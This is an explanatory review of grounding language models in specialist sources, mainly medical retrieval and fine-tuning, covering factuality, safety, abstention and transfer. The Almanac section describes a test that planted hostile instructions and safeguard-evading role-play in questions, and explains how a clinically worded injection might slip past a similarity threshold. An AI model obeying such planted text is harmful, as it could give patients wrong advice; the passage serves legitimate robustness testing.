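# Grounding language models in specialist knowledge: effects on factual accuracy and safety, and whether they transfer

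## What grounding, factual accuracy, safety and transfer mean

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They can answer questions about medicine, law or tax from what they learned in training, but some of their statements are false and just as fluent as the true ones. Domain-specific grounding is an attempt to reduce these errors by basing a model's output on an identified body of knowledge from one field, such as clinical guidelines or case law. People who build grounded systems expect them to make fewer false statements and behave more safely, and some expect work in one field to help in others.

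A domain is a field with its own questions, documents and standards for a good answer. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026), a survey of specialist search, describes a domain by its users and their tasks as well as the content they search. One of its examples is a doctor looking for a clinical trial that a patient could join. A parent might search some of the same medical literature but need a quite different answer.

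### Grounding by retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, grounds a model when someone asks a question. Software searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, for passages related to the question, then gives the model both the question and the passages. Suppose a parent asks, "My five-month-old has severe eczema. When can she have peanut?" Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) describe a medical RAG system of ordinary design in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They chose its parts after surveying 35 published studies. The system would handle the parent's question roughly as follows.

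Before anyone asks a question, the builders assemble the corpus and cut it into passages. Kim and colleagues combined 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the US index of biomedical research, with Wikipedia, 18 textbooks, a clinical reference work and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines. A badly placed cut can separate related advice. For example, the US guideline on preventing peanut allergy gives the age for starting peanut in one sentence and advises doctors to consider an allergy test two sentences later. A cut between the two leaves a passage that gives the age without mentioning the test. *Graph-Aware Late Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedical Literature* (2026) cites work on clinical decision support in which cuts adapted to the text gave 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for cuts of fixed length.

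Next comes ranking, the job of a component called the retriever. An encoder, itself a small neural network, turns every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar matters get similar lists. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into a list of the same length. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, give the usual score for a passage as a dot product:

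score(question, passage) = E(question) · E(passage)

The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and selects the passages with the highest totals. An older method, BM25, scores each passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Kim and colleagues used MedCPT, a retriever trained on records of PubMed searches.

Similar numbers are only a rough sign of relevance. A passage about schoolchildren with eczema and peanut allergy would score well on the parent's question without answering it. Some systems therefore add a re-ranker, which *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes as a slower, more accurate model that re-sorts the candidates after the fast search.

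The best passages then go into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Kim and colleagues supplied the top 16, together with the question and an instruction to give references. The model generates its answer from the prompt and from what it learned in training, and nothing forces it to follow the passages. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes how a model may keep using outdated knowledge from training even when the prompt contains newer guidance, or may rely too readily on a flawed passage.

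If all goes well, the answer cites the guideline and tells the parent that peanut can start at four to six months, after other solid foods, and that a doctor should consider an allergy test first. The parent can use the citation to check the answer, and still needs to, because the model generates citations in the same way as the rest of its text. It can cite a passage that does not support the sentence, or a work that was never among the passages. To find out what retrieval contributed, testers ask the same model the same questions without any passages. The result is the no-retrieval baseline.

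### Grounding by training

Builders can instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset from the field, such as guidelines or questions with expert answers. This changes the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so a hospital that adds a new guideline to its corpus can get answers based on it the same day. A fine-tuned model doesn't need a corpus when it answers, but Sunil and colleagues point out that it needs more training to learn new facts. There is also no passage to show readers where a claim came from.

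A model's weights retain traces of both old and new texts, which causes problems in a field that revises its advice. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a newer guideline differs from an older one. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong options and "I don't know". GPT-5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, chose the current recommendation 70.69% of the time and the outdated one 15.05% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because new guidelines appear less often in training text than long-established ones. Search tools only partly solved the problem in their tests, changing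 results by between −3.15% and +14.14%.

The two methods combine. A developer can fine-tune a model to work from supplied documents and then let a retriever do the supplying.

### Factuality, faithfulness and completeness

The parent's question is a good test case because the expert advice on it has changed. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended delaying peanut until age three. *The Long Arc of Recommendations to Prevent Peanut and Egg Allergies* (Lin, 2026) describes this advice as an expert consensus for high-risk infants. In 2008 the academy reported that convincing evidence for delay was lacking, according to *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines*. In LEAP, a randomised trial published in 2015, investigators assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both either to eat peanut or to avoid it until age five. Among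 infants with no skin reaction to peanut at the start, 13.7% of those assigned to avoid it had peanut allergy at five, compared with 1.9% of those assigned to eat it.

Based on that trial, Togias, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States*, recommended peanut from as early as four to six months for infants with severe eczema. Australia made a similar change in 2016, and food allergy among six-year-olds then fell from about 6.5% to about 4.5%, according to the University of Queensland's *Food allergies have dropped by 30%* (2026). This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, but it also supports the reversal in advice.

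Suppose the corpus still contains the 2000 recommendation, the retriever ranks it first, and the model tells the parent to keep peanut away until age three. The answer is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the documents supplied, whether or not they are true. But it is false, so its factuality, the share of a model's statements that are true, is zero. A checker that compares the answer only with its source will pass it. If the model had written "In 2000 the academy advised waiting until three", the sentence would have been both faithful and true, though of little use to the parent.

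An answer can also be true but unfaithful. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares the rules of faithfulness and factuality. Under both rules, a correct answer that adds nothing to the reference is acceptable, while a correct answer with a false detail added and a wrong answer that contradicts the reference are errors. A correct answer with a true detail that isn't in the reference is an error only under the faithfulness rule. All these cases assume that the reference is correct. With the outdated peanut advice, the rules disagree in the opposite way because the reference itself is wrong.

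The popular term "hallucination" does not consistently separate factual errors from inconsistency with a source. *HalluLens* (2025) uses it only for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data, so a false statement that matches the training data would not count. Other writers use it for any factual error.

Completeness is the share of the facts a good answer needs that the answer contains. Kim and colleagues call these facts must-have statements. For the parent's question, Togias and colleagues supply at least four: start peanut as early as four to six months; give other solid foods first; strongly consider a blood or skin test beforehand; and, if peanut goes ahead, aim for about 6 to 7 grams of peanut protein a week. Against that list, some possible answers come out like this:

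| Answer | Document supplied | True? | Faithful? | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No peanut until age three" | Advice of 2000 | No | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| "Start at four to six months" | Advice of 2000 | Yes | No | 1 of 4 |
| "Start at four to six months" | Guideline of 2017 | Yes | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| All four facts | Guideline of 2017 | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |

What belongs on the list is a matter of judgement. Allergy & Asthma Network's *Early Introduction of Allergens Linked to Drop in Food Allergies* describes a 2021 consensus of North American allergy societies that plays down testing before a child first eats peanut, regardless of the child's eczema. An examiner who followed that consensus might remove the test from the list, which would raise the short answer's completeness from a quarter to a third even though the answer is unchanged.

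### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Most answers are longer than one sentence, so evaluators score them by splitting them into atomic statements, each containing a single fact that they can judge separately. "Start peanut at four to six months, after other solids" becomes one claim about age and another about order. The instructions in *FactReasoner* (2025) require each statement to stand alone, with names in place of pronouns, and forbid adding or correcting anything. The ban on corrections matters because a language model usually does the splitting and might correct errors in the answer. If the answer gives 60 grams of peanut protein where the guideline gives 6, the statement must keep the 60 so that the error can be caught.

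Splitting an answer into separate claims can also distort it. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) illustrates its rules with a sentence on photosynthesis, and one of the resulting claims is that photosynthesis converts sunlight into glucose. That was acceptable as part of the full sentence but is doubtful alone, because sunlight supplies the energy while the carbon in the glucose comes from carbon dioxide. Medical advice can be distorted in the same way because much of it is conditional. For example, "start peanut at home" is sound after a negative test but reckless after a strongly positive one.

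In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o split the answers into statements and discarded sentences with nothing to verify. Medical residents and clinical fellows marked each remaining statement as factual if it agreed with an expert's answer or with established medical knowledge. A statement that nobody could verify counted as non-factual. For completeness, they scored each must-have statement 1 if the answer covered it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all.

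These marks give two kinds of factuality score. The statement-level score is the proportion of statements marked factual. The response-level score counts a response as factual only if every statement in it is marked factual. An answer with nine true statements and one false one scores 90% on the first measure and zero on the second, so readers need to know which measure a factuality figure uses.

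Experts do not always agree when they score answers. Kim and colleagues had a second annotator repeat part of the work and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Alpha was 0.742 for completeness and 0.512 for factuality. Small differences in factuality therefore call for caution, although they limited the problem by giving all four answers to a question to the same annotator, who did not know which system had written which.

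### Safe advice, misuse, and two ways of not answering

Safety has two meanings in this field. One is safe advice, which means that bad specialist information should not harm people who rely on the system. The other is resistance to misuse, which means that the system should not help someone who sets out to do harm.

The peanut case shows how bad advice hurts people. Lin reports that family-reported peanut allergy among US children rose from 0.4% in 1997 to 1.4% in 2008. The later trials make it likely that the old recommendation to avoid peanuts did harm, though the rise alone does not prove it, and a system that repeats the recommendation can cause the same harm. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more urgent example from thyroid cancer. A model relying on a 2024 guideline could advise a scan first and delay the choice of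 treatment. The 2025 version added that immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment may be most appropriate for invasive or fast-growing disease. Omissions can be as harmful as errors. Kim and colleagues warn against equating accuracy with clinical safety, because an answer can be correct in every sentence and still leave out the reason a particular patient must not take the drug.

Grounding that makes answers more accurate tends to make advice safer, but it could also make misuse easier. If someone asks how to make a poison, a correct and complete answer is more dangerous than a muddled one. A good score on medical advice is no evidence about how a model responds to harmful requests.

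Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish two reasons a model may not answer. Abstention is declining because there is no sufficient basis for a reliable answer, for example because the evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise. Refusal is declining because the request is harmful, even where the model could comply. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) similarly defines refusal as declining in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. The model should abstain if the parent's baby also had a rare immune disorder that no passage covered, and refuse if someone asked how to slip peanut into an allergic colleague's lunch.

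Papers use the term "abstention" differently. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to all non-answers and sorts them by cause: an ambiguous question, a limit of knowledge, or safety.

Abstaining can reduce correct answers as well as wrong ones, as the multiple-choice test by Guan and colleagues shows. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" on 36.67% of the questions, while the later GPT-4.1 never did. GPT-4.1 gave the current recommendation more often (71.11% against 44.95%), but it also gave the outdated one more than twice as often (16.85% against 7.59%). On the questions where each model chose a medical option, GPT-4o was right about 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 78%. Which model did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

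The two behaviours are distinct but related. Lim and colleagues found that altering a model to suppress abstention also made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise have declined.

### What can transfer, and how to measure it

Transfer is a gain in one domain from grounding a model in another. The facts in a corpus do not transfer, since a medical corpus contains no tax law, but four other things might.

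One thing that may transfer is the method for building a system, including how to split documents, which kind of retriever to use and how many passages to supply. Verberne and colleagues argue that many search methods developed for one domain work in others, and that looking at users and tasks, as well as content, helps to find the overlaps. But they also report surveys of professional searchers in which legal researchers and recruiters mainly wanted precise results, while patent and medical searchers wanted to miss nothing. The number of passages that suits a lawyer may therefore be too small for someone reviewing all the trials of a drug.

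Skill at using documents, learned through training, could also carry over to other subjects. A model fine-tuned to pick the relevant passage out of several medical ones and ignore the rest might do the same with tax documents. Testers can check by comparing how well the model uses tax documents before and after the medical training.

The third candidate is a habit of stating only what is known. Training that rewards a model for declining to answer medical questions beyond its knowledge might make it less likely to guess about tax, even without documents to consult. The last candidate is safe behaviour. This covers whether a model trained to be careful with drug doses is also careful with investment advice, and whether it still refuses harmful requests after training on a new field's texts.

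Let S be the domain that the grounding was for and T the domain of the test. Then:

transfer gain = score in T after grounding for S − score in T before

transfer ratio = transfer gain ÷ gain in T from grounding for T itself

In an invented example, a model answers 60% of tax questions correctly when given tax documents. After its developers fine-tune it to use medical documents, its tax score rises to 66%. When they instead fine-tune the original model to use tax documents, it scores 72%. The transfer gain is 6 percentage points and the gain from tax training is 12, so medical training gives half the gain of tax training, a transfer ratio of 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. All three tests use the same tax documents, so only the training differs. Tests of a recipe should also keep the documents the same. If a medical recipe comes with a new tax library, it should be compared with an ordinary recipe that uses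 the same library. Otherwise, any improvement from the library will look like transfer.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a related measure for models trained on mathematics. Their Transferability Index divides the relative gain in other fields by the relative gain in mathematics. Suppose the invented model's medical score rose from 50% to 70%, a relative gain of 40%. Its tax score rose by 10% of its starting value, so its index would be 25%, while its transfer ratio is 50%. Someone deciding whether to collect tax data needs the transfer ratio, because it shows how far medical training can replace tax training.

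Both measures become unreliable when a denominator is small. One model in the study by Huan and colleagues improved its mathematics average only from 27.7 to 32.3, yet its index for other reasoning tasks was +741.5. A second model, trained by another method, reached 53.8 in mathematics and had an index of +79.6. Most of the first model's index comes from a single planning test, on which its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3 after training, a relative gain of nearly 550%. A low starting score would not inflate a gain measured in percentage points, but a small denominator can still inflate a ratio of two such gains, and the ratio is undefined if training for T brings no gain. Part of a 6-point gain could also be luck, since a score of 60% on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

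## The case for grounding models in specialist sources

A general-purpose model's training text includes guidelines and textbooks, but also forum posts, advertising and advice that experts have since withdrawn. Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Almanac* that the model's answers therefore depend on correct information outweighing misinformation in that text. Supporters of grounding would rather choose the sources. They argue that specialist sources are vetted, current and checkable, and that a system built on them can decline to answer when the sources don't cover a question.

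### What the argument needs

The main reason to ground a model in specialist sources is that experts have vetted them. For example, 24 medical societies and organisations produced the German guideline on mouth cancer. They searched the evidence systematically, reached agreement through a formal procedure and graded their recommendations. A model that answers from the guideline uses that work. For this to help, the experts have to be right, unlike the American Academy of Pediatrics when it advised delaying the introduction of peanut. The guideline also has to cover the question, the retriever has to find the relevant passage, and the model has to follow it.

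Specialist institutions also revise their documents. Fukui, Kawata and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a retrieval-augmented generation system*, point out that hospitals often change their manuals and that fine-tuning a model on such material is difficult in practice. Retrieval avoids retraining, but someone must still remove the old version from the corpus. Two versions of the same advice use much the same words, so a similarity search may well rank the old one first.

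Citations let readers verify an answer if the cited passages support it and readers check them. Checking is easier for a short answer than a long one. According to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tracing each fact in a complex answer to its source remains hard.

The last claim is that a grounded system can detect when its sources don't cover a question. Developers can set a minimum similarity score and have the model reply that it lacks information when no passage meets that minimum. This works only if a low score means that the corpus has no answer. The system will decline questions it could have answered if the minimum is too high, and if it is too low, the model will receive passages on a related subject and may answer from those.

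### Almanac, an early clinical test

Zakka and colleagues tested accuracy and safety together. Their system, Almanac, searched a fixed list of medical websites, cut the articles into chunks and gave those with a similarity score above 0.83 to an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which wrote an answer with citations. Almanac also had a calculator. Physicians compared its answers with ChatGPT's on 130 questions: 25 in each of five specialties, plus five clinical calculations.

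Almanac scored on average 18 percentage points higher than ChatGPT on factuality. The gap was widest in cardiology, where Almanac scored 91% and ChatGPT 69%. Almanac scored only 4.8 points higher on completeness, which could be due to chance. It also got all five calculations right while ChatGPT got none, though much of that difference came from Almanac's use of a calculator.

This comparison cannot show how much retrieval contributed, because ChatGPT ran on a different model. The scoring also favoured Almanac somewhat, since the physicians judged factuality partly by whether the answer gave a valid source. Even so, the physicians preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time. Zakka and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had made ChatGPT sound more human.

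The researchers defined safety as how well a model resists being derailed, whether or not someone intends harm. They added hostile instructions to 25 of the questions, such as an order to give a wrong answer or a role-play meant to get around the model's safeguards. An attacker could hide such text in a patient's notes. Almanac scored 95% on this test, and ChatGPT scored 0%.

Almanac succeeded because the added text made the question less similar to the medical articles. The similarity scores fell below the threshold of 0.83, so the system replied that it had too little information. This was abstention rather than refusal, because nothing in the system recognised an attack. A hostile instruction written like a clinical note might leave the score above the threshold, and a harmless digression could push it below. In a test of unintended harm, the researchers removed key words from five case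 descriptions, and both systems scored 0%.

### Trials that count false statements

A cleaner test compares each model's answers with and without retrieval. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) did this with five models and the German guideline on mouth cancer in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions on 17 topics, from risk factors to rehabilitation. For each question, software searched the 156-page guideline by meaning and by shared words, re-ranked the best 20 passages and gave the model the top five. Another language model scored the answers without being told which ones had used the guideline.

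With retrieval, the share of answers containing false or invented material fell from 42% to 4%, and all five models improved on this measure. Accuracy rose by 0.64 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). The gain was clear in the three weaker models but small or uncertain in DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, which were more accurate to begin with.

The study's design limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Three surgeons also rated the answers, and they correctly guessed which ones had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, even after software had removed the citations. Vollmer and colleagues therefore put little weight on the surgeons' ratings, but the scoring model could have picked up the same cues.

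The trial's other limit is that its correct answers came from the same guideline that the retriever searched. Seventeen of the 50 questions asked how strongly the guideline recommended something, which a model can hardly work out from general medical knowledge. The trial is good evidence that retrieval makes models agree with a guideline, but it shows better medical advice only to the extent that the guideline is still right. This guideline dates from March 2021, more than four years before the models answered.

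A radiology study bears more directly on safety. Before many CT scans, staff inject an iodine-based dye, or contrast medium, and the wrong dose or a missed risk can harm the patient. In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 imaginary consultations to test Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. A radiologist found false recommendations in 8% of its answers without retrieval and in none with it. In one case, the model without retrieval recommended a total of 5 to 10 mL for a three-year-old weighing 15 kg. With retrieval, it used the child's weight to calculate the dose and recommended 22.5 to 30 mL.

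Even with no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. Three larger cloud models also made no such errors without retrieval, and the radiologist ranked all three above the grounded Llama. These results support grounding for a hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside company, but they provide little evidence about whether a hospital that can use a stronger model should add retrieval to it.

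*MEGA-RAG* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system for public health. It searches PubMed, World Health Organization documents and a database of biomedical relationships, and the model then writes several candidate answers. The system compares these with one another and with the evidence. If it finds a conflict, it writes a clarifying question, searches again and revises the answer. Xu and colleagues report over 40% fewer hallucinations and an accuracy of 79%, the best of the five methods they compared, though that still leaves about one answer in five wrong. The system is designed for yes-or-no questions.

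### Trials that use exam questions

Exams give less realistic questions but allow larger comparisons. Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, gave 14 models 449 multiple-choice questions from a course that cardiologists use to prepare for certification. The corpus held 123 guidelines and textbook documents. Every model scored higher with retrieval, nine of them by a statistically significant margin. The models that started lowest gained most:

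| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain (points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 | No |

Retrieval ended Llama's tendency to choose option A whatever the question, so part of its gain had little to do with cardiology.

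A model's gain also varies from field to field. GPT-4o gained only 4 points in cardiology. In *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input in radiotherapy*, which used 32 Japanese textbooks and guidelines, its score rose from 77.0% to 84.6% on Japan's exam for medical physicists and from 74.9% to 82.1% on the country's exam for radiologists. Perhaps GPT-4o had seen less about radiotherapy in Japanese than about cardiology in English during training, so the documents added more.

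*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) reports the largest gain for a single model outside cardiology. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52.15% to 65.57% on 488 questions from the Swedish exam for doctors, taking it past the pass mark of 60. But the researchers had built the benchmark themselves, so they knew what kind of questions it contained and could add documents to suit. They think the result shows that suitable context helps with specific questions, but not that retrieval improves medical understanding or makes a model safe for clinical use.

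The starting score also matters. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, scored 87.66% on the exam without retrieval. The benchmark counted an answer as wrong if it left out the option's letter, so Gemini's low score may partly reflect formatting rather than a lack of knowledge.

### Declining to answer about heart failure

Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, examined whether a system can tell which questions to decline. They used 109 questions that a patient or carer might ask. The system should answer 66 of them outright, such as which tests diagnose heart failure, and another 17, mostly about lifestyle, with advice to consult a professional. It should decline the remaining 26, which fell outside the corpus or called for urgent care, a diagnosis or a specific treatment.

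A language model sorted the questions before any search. It identified all 26 that the system should decline but sorted only 65% of the others correctly. A sorting mistake can lead the system to withhold a useful answer or leave out a needed caution. Because the sorting came before the search, the result is better evidence about the sorting model's instructions than about the benefits of a corpus.

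The retriever returned 93% of the relevant documents in its top seven results. The test was fairly easy because GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the questions from pages of the website the retriever searched. Real patients would be less likely to use the site's vocabulary.

### Cases where grounded systems did worse

In *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance*, Makino, She and colleagues (2025) collected 66 questions about exercise, diet and daily life from 16 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. GPT-4o without retrieval, two retrieval systems and a heart specialist each answered them. One retrieval system used questions and answers that the researchers had written from a single American Heart Association statement, and the other searched PubMed abstracts. Five specialists judged the answers to 20 of the questions without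 knowing the source of each answer.

The judges found agreement with the scientific consensus in 88% of ratings for GPT-4o and 80% for the heart specialist, but only 67% for the system with the curated database and 62% for the PubMed system. They found incorrect content in 29% of ratings for each retrieval system and 12% for GPT-4o. Makino and colleagues conclude that retrieval suppressed hallucination, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

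The comparison wasn't fair to retrieval, however, because both retrieval systems ran on GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o, and software translated their English answers into Japanese. On diet, the curated database did best, with 75% agreement against 60% for GPT-4o, although that rests on only 20 ratings each. On general lifestyle, it fell to 57%, while GPT-4o and the specialist both reached 93%, possibly because one expert statement doesn't cover everything patients want to know and the researchers had told the model to use nothing else.

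Better coverage would not necessarily solve the problem. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Rewthamrongsris and colleagues on using antibiotics to prevent infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart. Retrieval left the accuracy of one commercial model essentially unchanged and lowered that of two others. Supporters of grounding would expect it to help here, because the subject is narrow and has published guidelines.

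Grounded answers can also be easier to check but less accurate. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, health professionals scored answers to 100 consumer questions about eye conditions. The system retrieved from roughly 70,000 documents, most of them abstracts from eye journals. With retrieval, the average score for attributing claims to evidence rose from 1.86 to 2.48, while accuracy fell modestly but statistically significantly, from 3.52 to 3.23 (p = 0.035).

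### Legal research tools

Law seems well suited to grounding, because lawyers already work from large, carefully edited databases and must cite their authorities. Companies that sell these databases added language models and advertised retrieval as a way to eliminate invented citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested such products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools made fewer errors than GPT-4 alone, but they still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

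These figures are out of date because they describe products and models from 2024, but the problem they reflect is more lasting. A database that contains only genuine cases can still mislead, because a later court may have overruled a case or the case may come from another jurisdiction. Publishers can check that a judgment is authentic, but whether it governs a particular dispute depends on the details of that dispute.

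### Safety rules as a specialist source

Some developers apply the argument from curation to safety. If specialist texts help a model with medicine, policies and regulations might help it recognise harmful content. The Yuvion Team at Alibaba (2026), in *Yuvion LLM*, tested this through training rather than retrieval. They compared two versions of a model for content moderation, which means finding insults, pornography, prohibited goods and similar material. The two versions were trained in the same way, except that one's training also included a selection of safety policies, regulatory guidelines and expert annotations.

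The average score on 12 in-house tests rose 3.96 points, from 79.68 to 83.64. About half of that gain came from one test, on recognising insults, where the score rose from 70.64 to 94.84. Scores on the other 11 tests rose by an average of 2.1 points, though four fell slightly.

The jump on insults probably overstates what the policy texts taught the model. The general-purpose Qwen3 models the team started with scored 90.65 and 94.22 on their insult test before any safety training. If the ablation used the same test, the version trained without the policy texts had lost an ability it started with, and the texts prevented that loss rather than teaching something new. That would still be useful to a developer, but it is weaker evidence that reading the rules makes a model better at applying them.

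Both versions were also intermediate, fine-tuned on less data than the final model. The tests measured whether a model can label harmful content, which is a different skill from refusing a harmful request.

### What single-domain successes can show about other fields

Most of these trials favour grounding, as do most in the wider medical literature. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025, 18 of them on retrieval. They put the reduction in hallucinations at 30% to 50%. Their review covers healthcare, so it doesn't show whether retrieval would do about as well in tax, engineering or any other field with good documents.

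Published results may overstate how often retrieval helps, because people tend to publish what works. Suppose 40 teams each try retrieval in a different field, and it helps in 20 of them. If all 20 successes but only five of the failures are published, the success rate in print will be 80% instead of 50%. Nobody knows how many failed attempts have gone unreported in medicine. But Basu and Huynh found that small test sets and a lack of clinical validation were common, and they rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality.

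Reviews can also report failures as successes. Basu and Huynh write that a system by Gilson and colleagues for answering consumer questions about ophthalmology improved accuracy, but *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, the study of that system, reports that accuracy fell.

Tailored corpora are a more serious problem because they inflate results even when every result is published. The Swedish team already knew the questions when it could choose the documents, Vollmer and colleagues took the answers from the document they searched, and Zhang and colleagues had a model write the questions from the corpus. In each case the testers could be nearly certain that the corpus held the answer, whereas a working doctor or lawyer can't be.

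Yuan and colleagues checked for a related problem in their own work on epilepsy. They asked models to read a description of a seizure and judge where in the brain it began, giving them three similar cases from the same database as examples. A program that only looked up similar cases, without a language model, scored 55.72 out of 100. Some cases in the database had identical descriptions or came from the same publication. When they stopped the program from matching such cases to one another, its score fell to 50.43 and then to 48.97. Part of the original score had come from overlap between the questions and the material searched, and that part would not carry over to new patients.

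The trials also provide little evidence about transfer in the strict sense, because each medical team assembled documents for its own subject and tested the system on that subject. At best, their successes suggest that the general method of retrieving documents and giving them to the model can work repeatedly. Even that method varied widely, from supplying five passages of a single guideline to searching PubMed with several rounds of checking.

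Retrieval will probably help more in an untested field if that field resembles the ones where it has already worked. Trials in those fields mostly used questions that a guideline or textbook answers directly, and the biggest gains were in models with poor knowledge of the material. Questions about filing deadlines in an official tax manual are similar, but disputes in which two authorities conflict are not, even with a good library. A team entering a new field could learn more from running its own small trial than from the medical results, provided that outsiders write the questions before the team chooses its documents and that the trial includes a no-retrieval baseline.

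## The case for relying on strong general-purpose models

A hospital could also skip the specialist corpus and pay for the strongest general-purpose model it can get. Supporters of this choice argue that such a model has already learned most of what the corpus contains. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) notes that almost every medical model it tested relied mainly on PubMed for its extra training. Training data for general models often includes PubMed too.

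Size and general skill may matter more than specialisation. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that general models large enough to take in data from specialist fields often outperform smaller purpose-built ones. Adding retrieval or specialist training can also do harm. A retriever may supply the wrong passage, and *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that extra training on a narrow set of texts can make a model forget some of what it knew.

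The argument is strongest for knowledge that is widely published and stable. A hospital's own manual was probably never in the training text. New guidelines are scarce in that text, which may explain the outdated answers that Guan and colleagues found. But in several trials in the previous section, retrieval added least to the models that already scored highest without it, which fits the argument.

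Many general-purpose chatbots can now search the web, so comparing one with a medical product may mean comparing two kinds of retrieval rather than a grounded model with an ungrounded one.

### Medical models against their own base models

The first careful tests of this argument concerned training rather than retrieval. Developers usually build a medical model by further training a general model, called the base model, on medical text. Jeong and colleagues compared seven medical language models with their own base models on 13 sets of medical questions. With three worked examples in each prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the other 49.8%. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an extended version of the study, reports almost the same rates.

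These results contradicted many developers' claims, and Jeong and colleagues showed how those claims could have arisen. Small changes in a prompt's format can change a model's score, and the best format for one model is rarely the best for another, so the researchers chose a format for each model separately. In tests without worked examples, the medical models then won 9.4% of comparisons. They won 70.5% when the researchers instead gave both models the format that suited the medical model and counted any difference in score as a win.

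The 38.2% loss rate probably overstates how much knowledge the medical training destroyed. The researchers marked an answer wrong if it was ambiguous or just repeated the options. When they forced every model to pick an answer letter, losses fell to 14.7%, while wins stayed at about 11%. Many of the losses seem to have come from models that failed to answer in the expected form, but the extra training still brought little benefit in most cases.

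The models in that study are now several generations old, and the questions were all multiple-choice or similar. MedGemma, a newer family of medical models from Google, is better evidence for specialist training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma did only slightly worse on general tests than general models of the same size, and beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images. Its smallest version cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison, which could matter more to a clinic with a small budget than having the top-scoring model.

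Developers can also improve a general model without further training. Yuan and colleagues describe Medprompt, a method that selects worked examples similar to each question, has the model write out its reasoning, and combines its answers after shuffling the options several times. With this prompting alone, a general model matched or beat models fine-tuned for medicine on standard tests.

### LiveMedBench

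Exam questions that have been public for years may appear in a model's training text, along with the answers. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *LiveMedBench* by collecting new cases weekly from four online medical communities where verified physicians answer questions. They tested 38 models on the benchmark when it held 2,756 cases in English and Chinese.

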